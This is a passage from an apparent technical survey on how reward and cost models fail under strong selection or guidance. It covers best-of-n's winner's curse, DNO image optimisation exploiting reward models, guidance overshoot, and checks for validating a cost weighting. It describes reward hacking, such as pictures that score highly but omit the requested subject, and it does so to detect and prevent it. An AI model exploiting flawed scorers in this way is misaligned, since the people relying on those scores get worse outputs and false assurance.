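They showed this with 60,000 answers to one prompt from a small language model. In one version, the reward model was accurate except in the top 5% of its scores, where a higher score meant a worse answer. Once there were about 50 candidates, always picking the highest-scoring one gave noticeably worse results than a softer rule, which picks answer $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$. With a well-chosen $\lambda$, the softer rule's average true score was about 10% higher. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, with 25% label noise.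 With some of these reward models, the true score rose and then fell in the same way. When a higher reward meant a worse answer across the whole range of scores, the best choice was to ignore the reward model.

The remedy, HedgeTune, sets the strength of selection using a sample of answers with true scores, for instance from a more expensive judge. For the softer rule, it searches for the $\lambda$ at which the reward model's ranking no longer correlates with the true score among the selected answers.

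The same reasoning applies to a weight on cost. Let $h$ be the actual harm of an output and $c$ the predicted cost. Repeating the derivation for expected cost with $h$ in place of one of the costs gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_\lambda}[h] = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{P_\lambda}(h,c)}{\beta}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ never raises the predicted cost, but it reduces actual harm only while the two are positively correlated among the outputs the sampler currently produces. This correlation can hold on recorded data and still fail at a high $\lambda$, because raising $\lambda$ changes the outputs.

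*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied image-generation methods that use a reward's gradient to adjust the random noise from which a picture develops. Given a prompt for a picture of a fly and a reward for attractiveness, one such method, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it. With a reward for darkness, it produced almost black pictures that left out the requested white cat. Limiting how far the noise may move doesn't prevent this, because a tiny change in the noise can lead to a very different picture.

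MIRA instead penalises an estimate of how far the distribution of finished pictures has moved from the original generator's. People preferred its pictures to DNO's in 80.3% of direct comparisons. On animal prompts, MIRA's average reward was lower than DNO's, so a ranking by reward would have favoured the wrong method. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) describes a subtler failure of DNO. Over 30 optimisation steps, DNO added fine noise patterns that raised the score from a model of human preferences while the picture itself deteriorated.

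*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows that common forms of guidance overshoot even when the reward is exact, so a better reward model wouldn't fix every failure. To save time, these methods estimate the exact signal from a few sampled endings of a noisy output, often just one. In a Gaussian example where $\lambda$ times the variance is 1, the correct combination moves the mean two thirds of the way to the point with the highest reward and keeps a third of the variance. Guidance from one sampled ending moves the mean 108% of the way and keeps 14% of the variance.

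The benefit of sampling more endings grows very slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that with $k$ endings, the outputs differ from those with one ending by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log k}$. They propose instead to weaken the guidance while the output is still noisy. In the Gaussian example, the guidance starts at a third of its final strength. They report that on the image generator FLUX.1, this matched or beat sampling eight endings, with an eighth of the computation per step. With a reward for blue pictures, the weakened guidance kept an artist and her candles that were lost under full guidance.

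Guidance is also poor at moving samples between separate groups of outputs. If two groups are equally common and the reward is flat within each, half the samples stay in the wrong group however strong the guidance is. Collision costs can be flat in this way, because a path that narrowly misses an obstacle gets the same low cost as one that stays far from it. Generating $n$ outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward finds the right group with probability $1-2^{-n}$, or 94% for four outputs. With a learned scorer, however, this also brings back the winner's curse.

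None of these experiments measured a safety cost. The failures come from selecting on imperfect scores or from crude guidance, and there is no obvious reason a cost model would avoid them.

### Checks before trusting a weighting

The simplest check is to count the recorded plans that reach the desired reward within the cost limit, which requires no model. If none of 3,000 independent plans do, the true share of such plans is probably below 0.1%, and the models' scores for them are mostly extrapolation. For a language model, engineers can instead count qualifying answers among samples from the reference model.

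They can then train each model a second time from a different random seed and compare the two copies' scores on plans from the combined sampler, including half-denoised ones. If the scores differ much more on these plans than on recorded plans, the models' scores for the sampler's plans are unreliable. Similar scores are less informative, because two networks trained on the same data can make the same errors.

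Anyone who uses particles should run the sampler with 1, 4, 16 and 64 of them and measure reward and cost in a simulator. In the Gaussian tests, results with exact scores settled as the number of particles grew, but results with trained networks kept getting worse outside the data. If the measurements don't settle, fewer particles and smaller weights are safer.

The weights need their own sweep, from weak to strong, with the predicted cost plotted next to an independent measurement. The measurement can come from a simulator, from people or from a scorer trained on different data. *Spectral Evolution Search* takes the last approach for rewards, testing the outputs with a reward model other than the one being optimised. A widening gap between prediction and measurement means the sampler is finding outputs that the cost model misjudges. The plot should also show the distance from the reference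 model's outputs, since Zhai and colleagues found that DNO's outputs drifted further as optimisation continued. The right weight is one at which the measured cost is within the limit and the measured reward hasn't started to fall.

Finally, the chosen weighting should be tested on plans that weren't used to choose it. If about 300 plans all stay within the limit, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% exceed it, provided that the test conditions match those in use. Someone should also inspect the plans with the highest predicted reward and the lowest predicted cost, because the scorers' mistakes are most likely to be concentrated there.
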